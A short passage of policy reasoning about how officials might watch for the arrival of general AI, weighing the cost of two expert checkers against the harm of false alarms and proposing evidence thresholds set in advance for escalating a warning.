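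The checks wouldn't be fully independent, because the same leaked test or exaggerated claim could mislead both experts. Employing two experts full-time is still a small expense compared with the harm of missing general AI. A false alarm becomes harmful if officials announce it before the second check, since a rival country may speed up its own work and the public may take the next warning less seriously. Watchers could reduce that harm by deciding in advance how much evidence they need before they call in another specialist, tell a minister or make a public statement.
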